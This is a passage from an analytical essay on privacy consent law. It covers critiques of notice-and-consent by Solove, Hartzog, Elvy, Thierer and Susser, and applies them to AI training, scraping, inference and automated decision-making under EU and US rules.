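3. Did the way she signified agreement hide or play down important terms?
4. Did the company draw her attention to terms that would change the privacy rights she would reasonably assume she had?

Under this approach, a person could consent to some parts of a privacy policy and not others. Elvy thinks the test could show whether a company has met Solove's duty to obtain consent appropriately. It would give companies clearer guidance than Solove does, but it mainly tests whether the user had fair notice. Even a user with perfect notice can't tell what a company will later infer from her data.

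Elvy agrees with Solove that the law must sometimes go beyond consent, and describes their difference as "modest but important". She thinks consent should be meaningful whatever the risk, which could bring back the large number of consent requests he wants to end. She also finds it unclear how regulators would tell a high-risk use from a low-risk one. This gap is serious because the method of consent Solove requires depends on the level of risk.

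Solove warned in 2024 that contract law and other formalities would not make consent real and would only "add power to the fictions". He and Woodrow Hartzog, another privacy scholar, developed the point in *Privacy as Contract?* (2026), an *Iowa Law Review* article. They conclude that contract law is unsuitable for governing consumer privacy. They say it gives too little weight to unequal power, focuses on individuals while neglecting groups and society, and relies on bogus ideas of consent. In their view, applying contract law more consistently to privacy notices would make consumers worse off, and reforms would not fix the problem.

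This extends Solove's 2024 warning, which was mainly that a formal agreement makes weak consent look legitimate. He and Hartzog now add that consumer contract law has the same basic fault as privacy law, because both depend on the "individual control model", their term for roughly what Solove called self-management in 2013. They argue that consumer contract law needs rethinking for its own sake, not so that it can govern privacy.

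Consumers would lose little in practice if they couldn't sue over broken promises in a privacy notice, because as far as Hartzog and Solove can tell, those promises are generally not enforceable as contracts unless the terms of use incorporate them. Their conclusion is also compatible with Elvy's suggestion, since she would borrow a test from contract cases without treating privacy notices as contracts.

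### Who decides what is reasonable

Solove's duties require regulators and courts to judge what people reasonably expect and which risks are worth taking. Adam Thierer, in *The Pursuit of Privacy in a World Where Information Control Is Failing*, doubted in 2013 that the law could do this well. Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that privacy is too subjective for a fixed legal standard. He thought complaints about new technology often amounted to calling it "creepy", which gives companies and courts no guidance. He also argued that even a good standard would be hard to enforce, because digital information spreads so easily.

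Thierer's main example is Gmail. When Google launched it in 2004, privacy advocates objected to ads chosen by scanning people's emails and pushed for restrictions. By the summer of 2012 it had 425 million active users. He concludes that users adjusted their expectations in return for a free and useful service, which restrictions might have prevented.

This is a difficulty for Solove's duty about expectations. A regulator applying it in 2004 might have stopped Gmail's advertising, while one applying it in 2012 might have accepted the practice because people had grown used to it. If expectations follow whatever companies do, the duty protects people only until they get used to a new practice. But for the reasons Solove gave in his reply to the privacy paradox, Gmail's popularity doesn't show that its users understood or approved of the scanning.

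Thierer also objects on free-speech grounds, quoting the law professor Eugene Volokh, who argues that a right to control information about oneself is a right to have the government stop other people from speaking. This objection is strongest against laws that would let people erase what others have published, and weaker against limits on how a supermarket uses its sales records. Still, the US Supreme Court has held that restricting how someone uses or shares information can also raise free-speech concerns.

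Thierer's alternative is to educate consumers, give them better privacy tools, and enforce existing laws selectively. The first two are forms of self-management, so Solove's structural objections apply to them as well.

Kyi and colleagues propose *consent assemblies*, panels of randomly selected people who would decide on behalf of everyone affected, instead of leaving the decision to regulators or individuals. Organisers would choose members to reflect the population, including its range of attitudes to privacy. Members would hear from companies and independent experts, then consider one purpose at a time, such as improving websites. They could accept it, reject it or set conditions. The organisers would pass on only recommendations with at least 75% support, and individuals could opt out.

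The researchers illustrate this with two invented cases. In one, an assembly lets websites collect data to improve their design, but not to run advertising experiments on users. In the other, an assembly refuses to let a start-up train an image generator on photos that people had uploaded years earlier. Nobody has yet tested such an assembly, but citizens' assemblies on other subjects often reach broad agreement. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, three-quarters of proposed policies had more than 90% support.

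Solove wants the law to be guided by what people would agree to if they could give meaningful consent. An assembly could provide better evidence of this than a regulator's guess, because its members would have time to learn about and discuss the use. But its decision would not be individual consent, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not be specific enough for the GDPR. They suggest that assemblies could instead recommend default settings, or that legislators could create a new legal ground for the assemblies' decisions.

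They also acknowledge that assemblies would take time, that companies might try to manipulate them, and that individuals would lose some autonomy. Opting out would restore some of that autonomy, but only for people who kept track of what the assemblies had decided about their data.

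## Consent to AI data processing and automated decisions

Solove based his 2013 argument on shops, banks and websites. With AI, companies may also ask for consent to train a model on a person's data, use a model to work out facts she never disclosed, or let software decide whether she gets a job. In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2024; final version in the *Florida Law Review*, 2025), Solove describes most of these as old privacy problems made worse. He warns against "AI exceptionalism", the habit of seeing AI as so special that its privacy problems need separate treatment.

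### Training on data a company already holds

In 2023 the video-meeting company Zoom changed its privacy notice so that users consented to its use of data generated by the service "for any purpose", including AI training. Zoom also claimed a perpetual licence to train AI on users' content. The change attracted public attention, and Zoom backed down. Google and X also added lines about AI training that year.

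Solove says many American privacy laws permit such changes to privacy notices. A new line can matter legally because, as Solove and Hartzog point out, the notice often determines how far a company's statutory obligations extend. Data a company already holds has some protection. Since a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the FTC has treated it as unfair to apply a materially changed policy to old data without asking customers.

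Suppose customers of a translation website have uploaded contracts, love letters and medical reports over the years, and the site now adds a line to its privacy notice: "We may use the documents you submit to train AI models." Most of Solove's 2013 argument applies unchanged. Few customers will read the line, especially those who signed up years ago. Those who do can't tell what the models will be for. Solove says consent becomes "a blank check to do nearly anything" with generative AI, which people can put to countless uses.

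The number of companies matters less for AI training, because a customer who objects to all of it could have a privacy agent refuse every request. But refusing wouldn't protect her from the wider effects of that training. If she is a professional translator, she could still lose work to a model trained on other people's documents.

Under murky consent, the website would have to meet Solove's four duties. To obtain consent appropriately, it would have to ask customers directly, at least before using anything as sensitive as a medical report. Customers probably expect it to learn from their corrections to its translations, but they don't expect it to feed their letters into a general-purpose chatbot, so it would need their actual consent for that. A better translation tool would serve the customers' interests, as loyalty requires, but training a model for insurers to use against them would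 not. A model might also reproduce part of a medical report from its training data in a stranger's chat, a risk the website could reduce by removing names and leaving out the most sensitive documents.

The duties would therefore probably let the website train a translation model on filtered documents from customers who agreed, and not much else. This seems sensible, but two other conditions of murky consent are hard to apply to training.

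Customers must be able to withdraw consent at any time. The website could delete a customer's documents and leave them out of its next model, but it couldn't easily remove their influence from the current one. Solove acknowledges that even the drastic remedy of making a company destroy its algorithm is difficult to implement.

Murky consent also covers only the data that a purpose requires, but the purpose of a general AI system is so broad that this limit excludes little data. Solove quotes Josephine Wolff, William Lehr and Christopher Yoo, who consider it "nearly impossible" to meaningfully apply the GDPR's limits on purpose and quantity to training such systems.

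In Europe, the website might not need consent, because it could try to rely on its legitimate interests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law that would confirm in the GDPR that companies can use this ground to develop AI. People would have an unconditional right to object, but they would have to know about the training first, so this right has much the same weakness as the American opt-out.

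### Scraping

Google's new line was about training on "publicly available information", which can include data about people who have never used Google. Companies often collect such data by *scraping*, the automated extraction of large amounts of data from websites. Clearview AI built a facial-recognition tool from billions of photos it scraped from social media and other sites without asking the people pictured.

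Solove argued in 2013 that people's consent is defective, but people whose data a company scrapes haven't consented at all. Many state laws still permit scraping because they exempt publicly available data. Colorado's exemption covers government records and information that people have made available to the general public themselves, and California's is broader. The GDPR, by contrast, protects publicly available data in most circumstances.

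Solove disputes the idea that posting something publicly amounts to consent. He argues that people usually share information with a particular audience, such as others with the same illness, and that facts about them may also be private in practice because they are scattered and hard to find. He cites a 1989 case in which the US Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in FBI files on individuals, even though the FBI had compiled them from public records.

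Requiring consent would in effect ban most large-scale scraping, since a company that collects billions of photos can't contact everyone in them. Solove recognises that strict rules could leave AI without enough data. Solove and Hartzog (2024) also acknowledge in *The Great Scrape* that scraping makes web search, archives and useful research possible. Murky consent doesn't solve this problem, because it requires at least some weak consent to begin with.

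Solove would instead put duties on whoever holds the data. Websites would have to protect their users from scrapers, since letting a third party take personal data has the same effect as handing it over. Governments would have to attach conditions to the public records they release, such as a ban on certain uses.

These duties would protect people without requiring them to do anything. However, a website that blocked every scraper would also block researchers and new search engines. Large platforms could keep training AI on data their competitors couldn't access.

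### What AI can infer

AI can also produce personal data that nobody disclosed or published. In an October essay, *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, Solove (2026) argues that people can't have consented to inferred data because it goes beyond what the privacy notice told them. He also argues that the legal category of *sensitive data*, such as health and religion, breaks down when software can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones.

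Besides the Target case, Solove's evidence comes from academic studies, many from the 2010s. A 2018 overview covered 327 studies that inferred attributes such as income, health, religion and sexual orientation. In a 2014 study, researchers used Facebook activity to predict postpartum depression. Solove also reports that researchers could use people's Facebook likes to infer their political party with 85% accuracy, race with 95% and drug use with 65%.

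These three figures match a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel. They measure how often a model can tell apart two people, one from each group. Guessing would score 50%, so a score of 65% for drug use is weak evidence about any particular person. The figure for race covers only telling African Americans from white Americans. But AI has improved greatly since 2013, and even a wrong inference can do harm if an employer believes it.

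The first claim is too strong. A company can disclose the inferences it plans to make, and California already counts inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal data. Target could have written, "We estimate whether you are pregnant." But a company can't disclose an inference that becomes possible only with a later model. As Solove says, AI can find patterns that people don't see, and researchers keep discovering new ones.

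The second claim creates a dilemma for laws that require opt-in consent for sensitive data. If a shopping list can reveal an illness, lawmakers could treat shopping lists as sensitive, but then shops would have to ask permission for nearly everything. If lawmakers don't treat them as sensitive, companies can avoid the opt-in rule by inferring health data instead of collecting it.

Colorado has tried to avoid this dilemma by regulating sensitive inferences themselves. If a company infers someone's religion from location data showing visits to a mosque, it must delete the inference within hours unless the person explicitly consents, according to *Privacy by proxy*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But the company can't ask for consent from someone whose identity it doesn't know and whose data it never collected directly. The rule also might not cover software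 that treats mosque visitors differently without recording their religion.

Consent fails for different reasons depending on how a company learns a fact that someone hasn't disclosed. Aggregation can be as simple as combining a woman's address with her work timetable to learn when her house is empty. She disclosed both facts, and withholding either would have prevented the inference. To infer a pregnancy from lotion purchases, a company also needs data about other women that links such purchases to pregnancy. The shopper has no say over the other women's data, but she can still keep her own purchases out of the shop's records by paying cash.

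A company can sometimes learn about a person without collecting any data from them. If a man's brother sends his own DNA to an ancestry company, the company can learn about the man's genes too. Nobody asked for the man's consent, and he couldn't have prevented this by withholding his own data.

In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), Solow-Niederman argues that machine learning makes individual control unworkable, partly because it pools data about so many people. Solove and Hartzog agree in *Kafka in the Age of AI* (2024), calling control over one's own data "plainly inapposite" because AI makes decisions about one person from data about others. This is right about the man with the brother, but too strong for the shopper, who can still withhold the data the model needs to assess her.

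In *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026), Ignacio Cofone argues that individual control works "tolerably well" when someone can trace a particular harm to a particular disclosure. He thinks it fails when a system of many companies keeps reassembling information about people from public records, commercial sources and inferences.

### Decisions made by software

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

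Suppose a Spanish employer receives 4,000 applications for a job and wants software to reject most of them without anyone reading them. The employer asks applicants to tick a box agreeing to this. Parts of Solove's 2013 argument apply only weakly here. People apply for jobs far less often than they visit websites, so an applicant has time to think about the request. The possible harm is also immediate and clear, because she might not get the job.

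A job applicant can't judge how an employer's AI software will assess her, and she may fear that refusing consent will end her application. According to the GDPR's recitals, which explain its rules, consent should not be a valid ground for processing personal data where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, and this is a serious obstacle for an employer that wants to rely on consent.

The applicant's consent would mean more if she could refuse and have a recruiter read her application instead, without disadvantage. She would only have to choose between two ways of being assessed, not predict every future use of her data. She might sensibly prefer the software if she suspects that recruiters have rejected her for her age. But she still couldn't tell whether it was less biased, since that depends on how it treats all the other applicants. Solove makes a related point about credit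 reports in the United States, where people have a right to correct errors in their reports but no say over the method that turns the reports into scores.

The right to human intervention may not help her much either. Solove and Hartzog cite research by Ben Green on *automation bias*, people's tendency to defer to a computer's output. A recruiter who sees that the software has rejected an applicant may simply agree.

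Employers can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having someone approve the software's results. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The Digital Omnibus would loosen Article 22 by letting companies rely on its contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Companies would then have less reason to ask for consent.

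California has the opposite default, which lets businesses use automated decision-making technology unless people opt out. Its regulators finalised the rules in September 2025 and gave businesses until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in important decisions, including those on jobs, housing, education, loans and health care. A business must tell people before it uses the technology on them and explain on request how it reached its decision.

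A Californian applicant might not have that choice. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if she can appeal to a human who has the power to change the result. It also doesn't have to offer one if it uses the software only to assess her ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The second exception gives her less control but may protect her better, because she can't judge whether the software works or whether it discriminates.

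### Rules for companies in place of individual control

Solove and Hartzog contrast the individual control model with what they call the *societal structure model*, in which the law limits what organisations may do with data regardless of what people agree to. They want much more law of the second kind, and their main example is the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and puts heavier duties on high-risk ones. The Act generally treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, so its protections apply whether or not applicants consent.

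Solove and Hartzog draw partly on Franz Kafka's fiction to argue for this model. In one parable, a man wants to pass through a gate. The doorkeeper advises against it but does nothing to stop him, and the man waits for permission until he dies. Solove and Hartzog think people treat their data in a similar way and, if given control over it, "will give it right back".

In 2013 Solove's main point was that people can't manage their privacy. Now he and Hartzog add that many people wouldn't even if they could. The evidence for this is thin. They admit that Kafka exaggerates, and the research they cite includes Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people what to do. Clicking "accept" to reach a website is hardly comparable. Solove himself had also argued that not managing one's privacy can be rational.

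The addition also fits badly with the consent dilemma. Someone who understands a risk and accepts it anyway is the kind of person Solove wanted to protect from paternalism. The argument from other people's data is a better reason to regulate companies directly, because it doesn't depend on any view of human nature.

Direct regulation also has problems, and Solove discusses several in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*. Most laws let companies assess the risks of their own systems, which he compares to asking a fox to assess the danger to chickens. A general-purpose system has so many uses that nobody may be able to assess it properly in advance. Requiring regulators to review every system before release would come close to licensing, which could slow innovation, but waiting until after release might be too late to prevent harm.

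Making companies pay for the harm they cause would avoid some of this, because nobody would have to predict it. In *How to Maintain Our Privacy in the AI Age* (2026), an essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, Solove argues for holding companies accountable much as the law does with food and drug companies. According to Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026), his proposals include:

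- strict data minimisation,
- fiduciary duties, such as the duty of loyalty,
- liability for negligent or reckless design,
- liability for algorithms that cause harm, and
- review of technologies by a range of affected groups.

Liability works only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to a company. A rejected applicant can't sue over biased software if she never learns that software rejected her.

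### Disclosure without consent

Solove doubts that telling people more about AI will enable them to judge it. To assess an algorithm's risks, he says, they would have to become expert data scientists and examine the data behind it. A company couldn't show them that data without violating other people's privacy, and there would be far too much of it to examine.

In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, the philosopher Daniel Susser (2019) accepts most of the case against consent but argues that disclosure is still worth having. He says critics have judged notices by whether they make consent informed. This is a very high standard, because a person who consents usually gives up rights and takes responsibility for the outcome. Knowing much less can still be useful. An activist who learns that an app sells location data can leave her phone at home, and a woman who learns that software has cut off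 her welfare benefits knows there is a decision to challenge.

Susser adds that a notice can be useful even if most of the people who use it aren't customers. Regulators and advocacy groups have the expertise to read it and can act for everyone. Writing the notice can also change a company's behaviour. Many of the American banks that had to investigate their own data sharing found practices they decided to change. If notices no longer had to support consent, companies could make them shorter and clearer.

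Zoom's retreat in 2023 supports Susser's argument. Most users had surely not read the new terms, but enough people noticed them to make the company back down. Such pressure is less likely to work on a little-known company whose notice nobody watches.

Solove, like Susser, would keep privacy notices, so the two disagree less than it may seem. Together, their arguments suggest giving individuals and regulators different information. The job applicant needs to know that software rejected her, what the main reasons were and how to appeal. She doesn't need the source code, but the reasons could help her notice that the software had missed her degree. A regulator needs the error rates for different groups of applicants, which would reveal a bias that no single applicant could detect. Solove and Hartzog quote Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, who argue that institutions should justify their machine-learning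 models to regulators or other public bodies, not to individuals.

Susser's argument applies only partly to AI, because he was writing about privacy notices. A company can find out where it sends its customers' data and describe this accurately, but it may be unable to explain why a complex model rejected a particular applicant. A plausible but wrong explanation could mislead the applicant about what to challenge. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest for facts a company can establish, such as what data it used, whether software made the decision and how often the software's decisions are wrong.

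Susser also warns that disclosure could shield companies from scrutiny, since the mere existence of a privacy policy reassures some people. He imagines notices working alongside laws that forbid the most harmful practices. Without such laws, the applicant might learn exactly how an employer's software had treated her and still be unable to do anything about it.
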